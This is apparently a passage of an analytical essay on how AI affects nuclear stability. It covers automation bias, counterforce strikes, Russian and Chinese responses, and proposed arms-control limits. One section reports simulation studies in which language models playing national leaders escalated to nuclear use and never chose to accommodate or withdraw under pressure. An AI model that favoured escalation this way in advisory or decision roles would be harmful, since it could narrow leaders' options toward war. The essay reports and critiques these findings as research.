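All three paths depend on how people judge uncertain information, and an experiment has tested how they do this with a machine's help. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Horowitz reports that the students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events the computer failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other, completely reliable instruments.

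In a later experiment by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, about 9,000 adults in nine countries performed a military task, identifying aircraft, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to rely on it too much, while greater knowledge and experience helped to correct this. The participants were members of the public, so the result is better evidence of how training might help than of how often an experienced officer would make the mistake.

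Military professionals have trusted machines too much in war. Horowitz attributes the friendly-fire deaths caused by American Patriot missile batteries in 2003 partly to misplaced confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. But military professionals can also trust machines too little. He cites a survey in which soldiers who call in air support preferred aircraft with pilots on board to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

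None of these people was deciding whether to start a nuclear war. A president would have more time than a Patriot crew, far more at stake, and advisers to question the evidence. The advisers help only if they bring separate information. Suppose an error has to get past four people, each with a 30 per cent chance of catching it. If they check independently, it gets through about 24 per cent of the time. If all four rely on the same AI summary and so catch or miss the same errors, it gets through 70 per cent of the time.

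### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested language models in the role of leaders. The newest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), came out in August and covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

The best-known results come from *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London paper published in February 2026, in which three leading AI models played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but the Irregular Warfare Center emphasises that none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw when under acute pressure.

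RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that models don't automatically jump to attacks on cities or an all-out exchange, and that the most common endings are stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. This is compatible with the 95 per cent figure, which counts a single battlefield weapon as nuclear use, though even a war that stopped there would be the first nuclear war since 1945.

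In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries, and all five models they tested showed some escalation. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 100 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers changed with details of the scenario.

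These simulations are poor evidence of how a real leader would behave. The King's College games began in an acute nuclear crisis, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary dispute would turn nuclear. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and newer models may play differently. If Singer is right, no government will let a model decide.

They matter more for the advice that reaches a leader. The Pentagon already uses language models to help develop possible courses of action. If a staff asks a model for five options and it rarely suggests a concession, the president may choose among five ways of escalating. The staff can easily fix this by asking for ways to back down, but someone has to notice that they are missing.

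### Horowitz on overconfidence and experience

Horowitz argues that pessimists and optimists about AI and nuclear stability may both be right at different times. When a technology is new, people may think it works better than it does. He calls this the automation bias period and considers it the most dangerous, because militaries may trust algorithms too much with early warning, or overrate their surveillance and take chances in a crisis. After some failures, a "trust gap" can open, in which people distrust the technology even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked. With enough experience, expectations come to match performance, a stage he calls calibration.

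Too little trust in algorithms is also risky. If a good algorithm could identify a missile launch faster, leaders would have more time to think, but they would lose that time if officers ignored the algorithm. Horowitz also thinks, however, that a little distrust can help protect against automation bias.

His most important claim is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits this pattern, and that North Korea or Pakistan might be more inclined to automate. He considers the evidence too thin to support even a weak empirical claim, because militaries have only begun to use AI in this area.

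The claim accounts well for the weaker state's fears, but less well for the stronger state's temptation to strike first. The United States can be fully confident in its own submarines, keep AI away from its launch orders, and still overrate its ability to find Chinese launchers. A secure second-strike force might even make a first strike look safer, by persuading a president that the enemy would not dare to retaliate with its few remaining weapons.

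Learning how much to trust AI is also harder for a disarming strike than for most other uses. Drivers learn when to distrust a navigation app because they sometimes end up in the wrong place, but no country gets repeated attempts at disarming a nuclear power. Years of success against conventional targets could even create misplaced trust in a system that had never faced Russia's or China's full efforts to hide their nuclear forces.

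### The case that conventional strike weapons deter war

In a simulation in London in January 2019, officials and analysts from NATO countries worked through a crisis between Poland and a major European power outside NATO. Escalation was more likely at every decision point if Poland had long-range precision missiles. Some writers think that long-range conventional weapons could make war less likely, and Blagden (2020) makes a limited version of this case for Poland in *Strategic Stability and the Proliferation of Conventional Precision Strike*, a response to the simulation.

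Blagden objects that the exercise began with a crisis already under way, so it couldn't include any crises the missiles would have prevented. Poland could use the missiles to break up an invading force or to hit valued targets in Russia. Its new missiles can fly more than 925 kilometres, and Moscow is about 920 kilometres from the Polish border. Russia would also have to consider that Poland, which is closer to the danger than Washington, London or Paris, could start a retaliation that drew in the rest of NATO.

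The missiles could make crises less frequent but more likely to escalate, so their effect on the risk of war depends on the size of each change. Suppose that without them there would be ten crises in a century, each with a 5 per cent chance of becoming a major war, for an average of 0.5 wars. If the missiles cut the number of crises to six but doubled the risk in each, the average would rise to 0.6. If they cut it to four, the average would fall to 0.4. Blagden calls the overall effect ambiguous. He warns that such missiles may offer "enough pain to escalate but not enough pain to fully deter", and that Russia could mistake a Polish strike on its command posts for a NATO attack on its nuclear forces.

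His optimism doesn't easily apply to the United States. Poland planned to buy 70 of these missiles, enough to punish an attack but far too few to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. An American force large enough for a disarming strike would threaten that ability.

An Australian proposal, The Strategist's *Imagining Deterrence Without Nuclear Weapons* (2024), goes much further and suggests replacing mutually assured destruction with "mutually assured debilitation". Each side would threaten to paralyse the other's leadership, communications, logistics and main fighting forces with AI-guided cyberattacks, drones and conventional missiles. The Royal Australian Air Force has summarised the idea on one of its websites. A related paper published by SIPRI (2024) argues that conventional weapons can deter more credibly than nuclear ones, because a government could use them while at least trying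 to spare civilians.

This kind of deterrence is attractive because its failure would kill far fewer people. But a side that can carry out its threat more easily can also strike first more easily. If a surprise attack could paralyse the enemy within minutes, a side might lose only 20 units by striking first, 80 by being struck first and nothing if neither attacked. Either side would then have a reason to attack if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 25 per cent.

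The Strategist proposes making retaliation survivable with dispersed drones that stay hidden until they are ordered to respond. If these raised the loss from striking first to 75, the threshold would be about 94 per cent, and the arrangement would be as stable as one based on hidden submarines. It would work only if each side believed the other's drones would survive, and AI that finds hidden missile launchers could look for hidden drones too. The drones could also be used as easily to start a war as to answer an attack. Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack Russian bomber bases from nearby.

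The transition to the new deterrent would be more dangerous than the final arrangement. Russia, China and the United States would still have their nuclear weapons while they built the means to paralyse each other's leaders and communications. Because those leaders and many of those communications also control the nuclear weapons, every improvement in these means would look like preparation for an attack on a rival's nuclear deterrent.

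## How Washington, Moscow and Beijing respond, and what limits are proposed

Russia and China already accuse the United States of preparing a conventional splendid first strike. In the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, May 2025), they objected to plans by unnamed nuclear powers to attack first with precision conventional weapons, alone or combined with nuclear ones, and then use missile defences against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". Plesch and Galileo think this same two-stage attack is possible.

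Russia and China condemned Golden Dome by name. They also objected to American missiles based near their borders and to allied programmes for "deep precision strikes". They mentioned military AI in only one sentence, which called for more cooperation on it and didn't connect it with a first strike. In May 2026, days after talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, they called Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability", according to Wang in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*.

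Russia and China both gain from making the accusation. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, notes that they also blamed the American plans for "hardly surmountable obstacles" to arms control. But China was refusing three-way talks long before Golden Dome. Still, much of what they are both building makes sense only if they take the threat fairly seriously.

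### Russia's demand to count everything

Russia has long wanted arms control to cover missile defence and precision conventional weapons as well as nuclear arms. In 2020 and 2021 its diplomats proposed a "security equation" that would include every offensive or defensive weapon that could affect the strategic balance.

There is a good reason for the demand: a treaty that cut only nuclear weapons could make a disarming strike easier. Suppose Russia had 300 silos and an attacker had 900 conventional missiles within range, each with a 59 per cent chance of destroying its silo. If the attacker sent three missiles at each silo, about 21 would survive. If a treaty halved the number of silos but did not limit conventional missiles, the attacker could send six at each, and on average fewer than one silo would survive.

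But the demand is so broad that no American government is likely to accept it, and it would also require Russia to limit the precision missiles it uses against Ukraine. Moscow may value it partly as a way to refuse narrower deals.

The nuclear deterrence policy that the Russian Federation (2024) adopted in November 2024 reflects the same concern. Its list of the main military risks includes missile defences, precision non-nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons, uncrewed combat vehicles and strike systems in space. The policy also lowers the declared threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* notes that the 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", while the new one requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity.

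*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, interprets the change mainly as an attempt to frighten NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine, and as a sign that Russia's conventional forces have weakened. Events so far support this. Ukrainian troops were holding part of Russia's Kursk region when Putin signed the policy, and Ukraine bombed nuclear-capable aircraft a little over six months later, but Russia didn't use nuclear weapons either time. The policy permits their use in some circumstances but never requires it, and it lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of their use among its principles. But an American strike on hundreds of silos would be a far greater threat than anything Ukraine has done.

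Russian officials may also mean something different by deterrence than American officials do. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) writes that Russian "strategic deterrence" covers military and non-military measures in peace and war, and can include the use of force. A Russian commander might regard a limited strike during a war as deterrence, while an American one would see it as proof that deterrence had failed. Zatsepina worries that AI systems built around these different ideas could misread the other side's signals. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces.

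Russia's most visible response has been to build weapons that can evade missile defences. Putin presented several in March 2018, including the Avangard hypersonic glider, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. He tied them to the American withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences.

These weapons help warheads get past missile defences but do not help them survive a first strike. Avangard can manoeuvre around interceptors, but Russia bases it in silos, where an attacker could destroy it before launch. A strike that destroyed 93 per cent of silos would destroy about 93 per cent of the Avangards too. Mobile launchers and submarines offer more protection against a disarming strike, and Russia had both long before 2018.

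### Why China is building more weapons

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, is the government's fullest recent account of its policy. It repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and its view that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts before others join. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control* calls it China's first statement on nuclear policy since the rapid expansion of its arsenal became public. Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) notes that the white paper does not commit China to restricting any particular weapon.

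Rust (2025) writes in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* that the document may also disappoint readers who wanted more detail about China's arsenal, but he thinks such openness was never likely. A government that fears a disarming strike has good reason not to publish where its warheads are or how many silos hold missiles. The secrecy also leaves outsiders to guess why China is expanding its arsenal so much.

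One explanation is that China fears an American attack and wants enough weapons for some to survive it and get through missile defences. It would need 800 warheads to land 20 if the attack destroyed 95 per cent of its force and defences stopped half of the rest. It would need 400 if the attack destroyed 90 per cent, and 1,600 if it destroyed 97.5 per cent. Fear could therefore justify anything from fewer warheads than China has now to more than the Pentagon expects it to have in 2035, so outsiders can't infer much about the motive from the size of the arsenal.

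The kinds of systems China is buying are better evidence of its motives, and they fit a country worried about surviving a first strike. Even if many of its 320 new silos are empty, a conventional attacker would need nearly 1,000 missiles to target them all, at three per silo. Early-warning satellites would give China time to launch its own missiles before those arrived.

The timing of China's build-up is harder to explain. Golden Dome can't have started it, because researchers found the new silo fields in 2021 and Trump ordered Golden Dome in 2025. Vulnerability alone doesn't explain the timing either, because Wu found that China had lived for decades with a retaliatory force that might not survive a first strike. Either China's estimate of American capabilities or the amount of risk its leaders would accept must have changed.

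A second explanation is that Beijing wants more freedom to use conventional force, especially against Taiwan. If American leaders expected heavy nuclear losses in any large war with China, they might stay out. This would explain why China would want far more than a minimal deterrent, and why it has nuclear missiles for regional targets as well as the American mainland. But regional missiles would also be useful to a country that feared losing a conventional war and wanted a limited nuclear reply.

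China's leaders may also believe that a great power's arsenal should match its status. In September 2025 they paraded new intercontinental missiles through Beijing. The parade fits a desire for status, but a government that relies on deterrence also has to show its rivals some of its weapons.

Fear of a first strike best explains China's silos and warning satellites, but its desire for leverage over Taiwan and for equal status helps explain the size and timing of its nuclear expansion. American limits on interceptors and conventional missiles might slow the build-up if fear were the only cause, but China might accept those limits and keep building if it mainly wants leverage or status.

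### The United States and its two rivals

American officials deny wanting the ability to disarm Russia or China, but they do want to be able to attack nuclear forces. In 2013, the Obama administration published a summary of guidance that told the military to keep significant counterforce capabilities and rejected a strategy of aiming only at cities. American officials see these capabilities as a way to limit damage and reassure allies, while Russian and Chinese planners see them as a threat to their silos.

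Washington has also changed its position on missile defence. In 2022 the Biden administration said it would rely on nuclear deterrence rather than interceptors against a large Russian or Chinese attack. Trump's order of January 2025 extended the planned defence to missiles from these "peer and near-peer adversaries". It also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch and promises to guarantee America's secure second strike. Every part of the order is consistent with wanting only to protect cities, but also with preparing for a first strike.

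As China's nuclear arsenal grows, American planners have to consider how to deter Russia and China together. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes a shift from an order led by Washington and Moscow to a "more volatile tripolar one". American officials disagree about how many weapons the United States needs to deter both rivals. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in June 2023 that the United States didn't need to outnumber its rivals' combined forces to deter them. Four months later, a commission appointed by Congress said that the size of the American force had to account for possible combined aggression by Russia and China.

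Sullivan's view is convincing if the aim is retaliation, because the same surviving submarines could threaten either country's cities. It is less convincing for counterforce, which aims to destroy both countries' missiles before launch. Each new silo then adds a target, which makes facing two rivals much more expensive than facing one.

American silos and bombers are also exposed to conventional attack. Such an attack wouldn't disarm the United States, which would still have its submarines, but the exposure gives Washington a self-interested reason to consider limits on long-range conventional missiles.

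### How three arsenals alarm one another

A force that its owner considers only adequate can look like a first-strike force to each of two rivals. Suppose country A faces B and C, which each have 300 launchers in known positions, and each of A's weapons has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a launcher. A buys 1,200 weapons, enough to send two at every launcher, and expects about 27 of each rival's launchers to survive.

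B's planners don't know whether A would divide its weapons equally between B and C. If A sent all 1,200 at B, only two or three of B's launchers would survive on average. C's planners make the same calculation. Each rival needs 475 launchers for 27 to survive an attack by A's whole force, and A then needs 1,900 weapons to send two at every launcher.

| Stage | A's weapons | Launchers in each rival | Survivors in each rival if A divides its weapons equally | Survivors if A attacks only that rival |
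|---|---|---|---|---|
| A builds for two rivals | 1,200 | 300 | 27 | 2.4 |
| B and C respond | 1,200 | 475 | 116 | 27 |
| A catches up | 1,900 | 475 | 43 | 3.8 |

After one round, there are 700 more weapons and 350 more launchers, and B and C feel nearly as exposed as at the start. Nobody in the example wanted to strike first. B's worst case may be too pessimistic, because A would have nothing left to use against C if it fired everything at B, but a government that plans for the worst would probably build the launchers anyway.

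Better targeting can have the same effect without new weapons. If software raised the chance of destroying each launcher from 70 to 90 per cent, the number of survivors in the first row would fall from 27 to three.

Geography makes it hard to deploy a weapon that threatens only one rival. A Tomahawk based near Tokyo to deter China could also reach Vladivostok in Russia, about 1,070 kilometres away. Orbital interceptors built to stop a few North Korean missiles would also pass over China. Washington could tell Moscow that the missiles in Japan are for China, but Moscow would have to trust that American intentions won't change while the missiles are there.

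### The treaty gap and the Shenzhen summit

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Before it expired in February 2026, Putin offered to keep respecting its central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump rejected the offer, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that includes China. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

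The three presidents met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits on weapons and didn't mention AI.

Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders gave no time frame for the dialogue. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, points out that their countries, Britain and France made the same declaration about nuclear war in 2022, and went further then by expressing a desire for progress on disarmament. The five have also held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results.

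Officials' comments around the summit give little reason to expect a treaty soon. Beforehand, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia was ready to discuss disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant (2026). Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, told Fox News that a future framework with both countries was possible, Lenta.ru (2026) reported. But the day after the summit, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or among all three countries, according to the Russian state outlet RT (2026).

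### A successor to New START

A new treaty on launchers and warheads would be the easiest of the proposed limits to check, because American and Russian inspectors have checked such limits before. Both countries can count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Under New START, inspectors could also visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads. These visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed, but both sides know how to restart them.

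The main political obstacle is China's place in the treaty. Beijing refuses three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. An equal limit of 1,550 deployed warheads wouldn't constrain China, which has only about 620 warheads in all. A limit at present levels would constrain China but leave it permanently outnumbered, about six to one by the United States and seven to one by Russia. Neither limit would satisfy both Washington and Beijing.

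Kimball suggests starting with a freeze. The three countries, with Britain and France, would stop enlarging their nuclear forces and promise not to put extra warheads on existing missiles. Meanwhile, Washington and Moscow would negotiate a full successor to New START. Satellites could detect new silos, but not extra warheads inside a missile or missiles loaded into existing silos. With 320 new silos and perhaps a hundred loaded, China could more than double its number of silo-based missiles without building another silo. Preventing that would require inspections, which China has never accepted for its nuclear missiles.

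A treaty between the United States and Russia alone would still help by restoring each side's official count of the other's forces and slowing one part of the three-way arms race. But it couldn't settle Russia's complaint about conventional weapons. New START counted conventional as well as nuclear warheads on intercontinental missiles, but left out Tomahawks and other conventional cruise missiles.

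### Limits on conventional missiles

A limit on long-range conventional missiles would address the attack more directly. The best precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

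A complete ban was fairly easy to verify, because finding a single missile of that type would prove a violation. A numerical ceiling is harder, because inspectors would have to find nearly all the missiles to know there were too many. Ships add to the difficulty, because American destroyers fire Tomahawks and air defence missiles from the same launch tubes, and an observer can't see which ones a closed tube contains. If a ship has 90 tubes and 30 Tomahawks, a rule that counted every tube would count three times as many Tomahawks as the ship carries. A rule based on actual missiles would require inspectors to open tubes on warships, which navies strongly resist.

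Basing limits would need less intrusive checks. The three powers might agree, for example, to keep ground-launched missiles at least 2,000 kilometres from each other's nuclear bases. Satellites could look for the launch vehicles, although finding them could be as hard for arms-control monitors as for an attacker. A government that broke the rule would need days or weeks to move enough missiles forward, and its rival could use the warning to disperse its forces. Ships and aircraft could still carry the same missiles closer, so the limit would mainly prevent a short-warning attack from land.

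All three governments would object to serious cuts in these missiles. The United States wants them in case of war over Taiwan or in Europe, Russia uses them against Ukraine, and China has a very large regional missile force to keep American ships and aircraft away. Russia and China complain about American missiles near their borders but haven't offered to give up their own. American allies in Asia and Europe are also buying such missiles and would have to take part in any cuts.

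The objections to exchanging information are weaker. Each country could declare how many long-range conventional missiles it has and notify the others before moving large numbers of them. Even a rough declaration would help a defender rule out some worst cases, though it would be nearly useless if the countries didn't believe each other.

### Limits on interceptors

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that neither superpower would have to build more weapons to get past them. A later protocol allowed each side one site with up to 100 interceptors. The United States withdrew in 2002, saying it had to defend itself against smaller nuclear powers.

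A modern version of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could allow enough ground-based interceptors to stop a few North Korean missiles but too few to stop a Russian or Chinese retaliation. The United States keeps its 44 ground-based interceptors in silos at known sites, and other countries can count the silos by satellite. Interceptors on ships are harder to count because the same launch tubes can hold other missiles. The treaty might also have to limit large radars, which take years to build and are easy to find.

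Orbital interceptors are the most urgent case because nobody has deployed any yet, and a ban would be simpler to verify than a later ceiling of, say, 1,000. Other countries can track satellites and would notice thousands of unexplained launches, but they might not be able to tell a few interceptors from ordinary satellites. A ban would therefore work better against a large constellation, the only kind that could threaten a major retaliatory strike, than against a few hidden weapons.

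In their 2025 statement, Moscow and Beijing called for negotiations on their draft treaty against weapons in space. Washington has long objected that the draft lacks adequate means of verification and doesn't stop countries from building ground-based weapons that destroy satellites. Both objections are fair. The draft would also let Russia and China keep their ground-based defences, including the interceptors around Moscow.

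Trump's order is the larger obstacle because it requires interceptors in orbit. A later president might trade them away, especially if Congress won't pay for them. Until then, Russia and China have to plan for a shield that may never be built, and the new missiles they build in response could remain in service even if the United States abandons it.

### Keeping away from submarines and command systems

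Governments could also agree to stay away from each other's retaliatory forces in peacetime. One old idea is to reserve areas of sea for each country's missile submarines and keep foreign attack submarines and underwater drones out.

Such an agreement could help even if an attacker meant to break it. In Stefanick's example, the hunters needed about 63 days on average to find each missile submarine. If they had to start outside its patrol area when a war began, the submarine would probably be safe for weeks. Without the agreement, an attack submarine might already be following it on the first day.

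Verification would be hard because a country would have to detect the intruder itself, and publishing the evidence could reveal how good its sensors were or where its own submarine had been. The United States also has strong reasons to object. Its navy wants to be able to operate near Russian and Chinese bases in a conventional war, and a protected zone in the South China Sea could look like American acceptance of China's claims there. A narrower promise not to follow missile submarines continuously in peacetime would avoid the territorial problem but would be just as hard to verify.

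A pledge not to attack nuclear command systems would protect the people and equipment needed to control a crisis. India and Pakistan set a partial precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of these installations each January. Washington, Moscow and Beijing could similarly list early-warning satellites, radars and command posts that none of them would attack.

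The lists would create problems where nuclear and conventional forces share command links. If China listed a command post that also directed missiles at American ships, the United States would be promising to leave a useful conventional target alone, and China would have a reason to move more conventional commanders into buildings on the list. If China left the post off, the pledge would not protect some of its nuclear links. The pledge would work best for warning satellites and communications used only for nuclear forces.

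Cyberattacks are even harder to cover, because software planted to spy on a network can sometimes also disable it. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that they want both governments to prepare for this. A pledge would help only if the accused government could quickly persuade the other that it hadn't ordered the attack.

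For now, governments rely mostly on threats. The United States, in a 2018 review, and Russia, in its 2024 policy, both listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems as possible grounds for a nuclear reply. These threats discourage deliberate attacks, but they also increase the danger if an attack happens by accident.

### Human control and the talks on AI

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement ruled out a fully automatic launch, which neither government said it wanted. It included no means of verification, and Russia was not part of it.

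The statement also covers very little of what AI might contribute to a splendid first strike. Software could find the launchers, choose the conventional weapons and advise a president that the enemy was nearly disarmed, while a human still controlled every nuclear decision. The statement's main value is as a shared rule that the two governments could build on.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an American system hacked a Chinese radar by mistake, for example, officials would have someone to call. A channel like this requires no inspections, but it helps only if officials on the other end answer quickly and know what their own software has done.

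Before the Shenzhen meeting, Russia joined talks on restricting AI in nuclear arsenals. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that negotiators had chosen the subject because agreement looked possible. The three leaders still left the subject out of their declaration.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the 2024 statement because it would include conventional weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). As reported, the rule would arguably allow a person to approve 1,000 targets in a day.

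### Why software is harder to verify than launchers

Targeting software is harder to inspect than a missile silo, which takes months to dig, stays in one place and shows up in satellite images. A military can copy the software in minutes, keep it on ordinary computers and change it overnight. An inspector's report on Maven's old language model, for example, would have been useless within months.

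The difference between safe and threatening software may also be very small. If a program's detection rate rises from 90 to 99 per cent, it misses two launchers out of 200 instead of 20, with no change to any building or vehicle. The same program can search for tanks or lost ships, so a ban on software able to find missile launchers would cover much of what armed forces use every day.

Inspectors could in theory examine the code and test it. But a program's performance depends on the sensor data it receives, and a government could give inspectors poor data to make the software look weak. A fair test would reveal what the software could find, and a rival could use the results to design better decoys.

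Cryptography can solve a small part of the problem. A government could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of a program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later confirm that the file was the same without reading it. They still wouldn't know what the program did, or whether the military was using a different one in another building.

Zatsepina accepts that AI could help monitor compliance with arms control agreements. She doubts that the stabilising uses of AI will prevail, because they depend on transparent algorithms, common rules and trust, all of which are in short supply among the three governments. Her argument is strongest for agreements about the software itself. Using AI to count silos in satellite images would require much less trust, since each government could run its own program and compare the result with the number another government declared.

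Arms control can therefore restrict AI-driven targeting mainly by limiting the equipment it depends on, since software needs sensors to follow a launcher and missiles to destroy a silo. A limit on missiles near a border or interceptors in orbit would reduce the danger whether or not the software works well.

Governments can also make their own forces less vulnerable. CNAS recommends making American space and computer networks more resilient, partly to give rivals less reason to attack them. Hardened communications, more warning satellites and submarines that spend more time at sea would protect a country's ability to retaliate without helping it strike first. These measures may be the easiest to adopt because no rival has to sign an agreement or allow an inspection.
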